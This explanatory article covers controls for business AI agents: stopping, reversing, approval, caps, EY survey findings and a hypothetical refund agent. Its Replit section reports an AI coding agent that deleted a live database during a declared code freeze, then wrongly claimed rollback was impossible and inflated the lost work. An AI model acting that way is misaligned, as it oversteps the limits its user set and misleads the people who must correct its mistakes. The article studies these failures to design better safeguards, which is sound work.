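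Stopping an agent can also cause problems. If the refund agent has cancelled a replacement lamp but not yet paid the refund, stopping it leaves the customer with neither the replacement nor the refund. The retailer therefore needs a list of unfinished cases for clerks to complete. It also has to cancel the agent's login and hold any queued payments, which may otherwise go out after the agent has stopped.

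Being able to stop an agent is of little use if nobody knows when to do it. In EY's survey of 1,754 executives, 65% said they could halt an agent or withdraw its access immediately. But 44% could stop one but could not detect out-of-control behaviour before it did damage, according to GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026). If both figures are shares of the whole sample, only about 21% could do both. Chief executives were less likely than other top executives to say they could stop an agent immediately (46% against 67%), so some respondents may not have known whether they could.

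### Undoing what an agent did

Reversal is the last control and the only one that can repair harm from a mistake the others failed to prevent. It works well on the retailer's own records, much less well on payments, and not at all on information that has reached a stranger. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats such lasting effects as a separate kind of failure, in which the system returns to its earlier state but the consequences outside it remain.

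Restoring a copy can also erase correct changes. If the agent corrupts some customer accounts at noon and the retailer restores them all from the midnight copy, every correct change that customers made that morning is lost. A record of each change lets the retailer undo only the agent's changes, but it costs more to store and takes longer to apply.

The retailer should stop the agent first, then have a person or a separate system make the repair from the bank's records. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warns that an agent can compound one wrong decision with further actions based on it. A refund agent that discovered it had overpaid a customer might charge the customer's card, charge it again when the first attempt seemed to fail, and then refund both charges.

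Firms also need to practice reversing an agent's actions. EY recommends rehearsing recovery the way firms rehearse their response to a cyberattack. A retailer that has never restored an account may find out during an incident that its backups are incomplete.

### Firms that can notice, stop and reverse

Few firms have all of these arrangements in place for most of their agents. EY's survey covered 25 countries and ran from 17 July to 19 August 2026. All the executives worked at organisations that used agents and had annual revenue or budgets of at least $250 million. EY counted three conditions in turn:

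| Condition, for most or all agents | Organisations that met it and those above it |
|---|---|
| Constant monitoring, with a log of each agent's actions | 26% |
| Detection of runaway behaviour before it causes financial or operational harm | 11% |
| A set procedure for stopping and reversing wrong actions | 6% (105 organisations) |

EY's 3 December announcement of the results had a headline about savings (EY, 2026). Of the 105 organisations with all three, 64% named time or cost savings as a leading benefit of agents, compared with 39% of the others. These 105 also gave their agents more authority, with 39% letting them initiate financial transactions, compared with 20% of the others.

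The two groups had problems equally often but differed in how many had stopped every wrong action before it took effect (77% against 62%). Only the 1,204 organisations that had seen a wrong action answered that question. If the 105 were as likely as the rest to have seen one, the 77% is based on about 72 of them, and the true gap could plausibly be from 5 to 25 points.

The gap may have little to do with the three conditions. EY warns that the comparison does not show causation, and that firms already doing well may invest more in controls. Industry could also explain part of the gap. Telecoms companies and banks made up 32 of the 105 organisations (30%) but only 13% of the whole sample, and none of the 93 healthcare organisations met all three. Banks had systems for holding suspicious payments long before they had AI agents. It would be fairer to compare banks that met the conditions with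 banks that did not.

A procedure for reversing actions also seems unlikely to help prevent them from taking effect, since reversal comes afterwards. Detection or a quick stop is a more likely explanation. EY could test this by comparing the 6% with the organisations that met only the first two conditions.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database of executives' contact details, which its user had told it to leave alone. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which provides tools for making and running software. He had been working with the agent for nine days and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no changes, according to an interview article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

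On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the database during the freeze. The agent had told him that Replit could not roll back a database and that every version was gone. In a later post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and "the rollback did work". He got the data back, but Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so it is not certain how much of it was automatic.

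The agent's other statements were also unreliable. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it had destroyed "months of work", but the work with the agent had taken nine days. The article also quotes its claim to have "panicked instead of thinking", but a model's description of panic is not evidence of what caused the deletion. The Stack quotes Replit documentation stating that a rollback included database changes, so the documentation would have given a user better advice than the agent did.

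Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. The agent was working on an unfinished app but could reach the live data. The freeze was only an instruction, and no separate system enforced it.

| Control | Likely effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| Access | A login limited to a test database would have prevented it |
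| Check at the moment of action | A rule against deleting live data during a freeze would have blocked it |
| Cap | A limit on deleted records would have helped only if it covered a single command that deletes everything |
| Approval | Lemkin would probably have refused, unless he was approving by habit |
| Automatic stop | It would have come too late, because the deletion could be a single step |
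| Reversal | It recovered the data, after the agent had said that it could not |

Masad said that Replit had started to separate development databases from production ones automatically, which addresses the cause most directly. The company also worked on its rollback system and on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss changes but not make them. With that mode, the software would enforce a freeze. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

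This reconstruction relies on posts by the user and the chief executive, and we can't tell from one case how often separation prevents such failures. But the access limit has a clear advantage over the other controls in this case, because it would have worked even if the model had ignored the freeze, the user had clicked through a warning and nobody had been watching.

### Large refunds without approval

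At level 4, its highest level of authority, the agent would pay refunds over $50 without a clerk's approval. If they average $400, the 500 large refunds a month come to about $6,700 a day. The controls might be:

| Control | Setting at level 4 |
|---|---|
| Access | A login for one customer's order that expires after ten minutes |
| Check at the moment of action | No refund above the price paid, and no second refund for the same item |
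| Caps | $10,000 a day for all large refunds, and one a month per customer |
| Approval | None for single refunds; a manager must approve a larger budget or a restart |
| Automatic stop | After three refusals in a row, or once the daily budget runs out |
| Reversal | Each payment waits a day before it leaves, and staff can cancel it |

The daily budget limits the loss from a runaway agent to $10,000 a day. If staff check a sample every day and find the problem before the first payments go out, they can cancel all the payments. Customers would wait no longer than they do now if a clerk's review already takes a day.

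Whether this is better than approval depends on the agent's error rate. Clerks currently spend $1,000 a month reviewing large refunds and prevent four errors worth $500 each, so dropping the review would cost the retailer $1,000 a month overall. Review costs more than it saves once fewer than 0.5% of large refunds are wrong. The new check against the price paid could bring the error rate below that level. If it caught four of the five monthly errors, clerks would be spending $1,000 a month to prevent an average loss of $400.

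To show that the error rate was below 0.5%, the retailer would need to check about 600 large refunds without finding an error, or about 950 if it found one. It would take almost two months to receive 950 large refunds, and clerks should keep approving them during that time.

The original full-access version of the agent could also change addresses by itself. The budget and the price check don't make that safer. The retailer could write to the customer's old email address and delay parcels to the new address for two days, but someone fleeing a violent partner may share an email account with the partner. A clerk who reads the complaint has some chance of noticing this, so the retailer should keep requiring approval for address changes.
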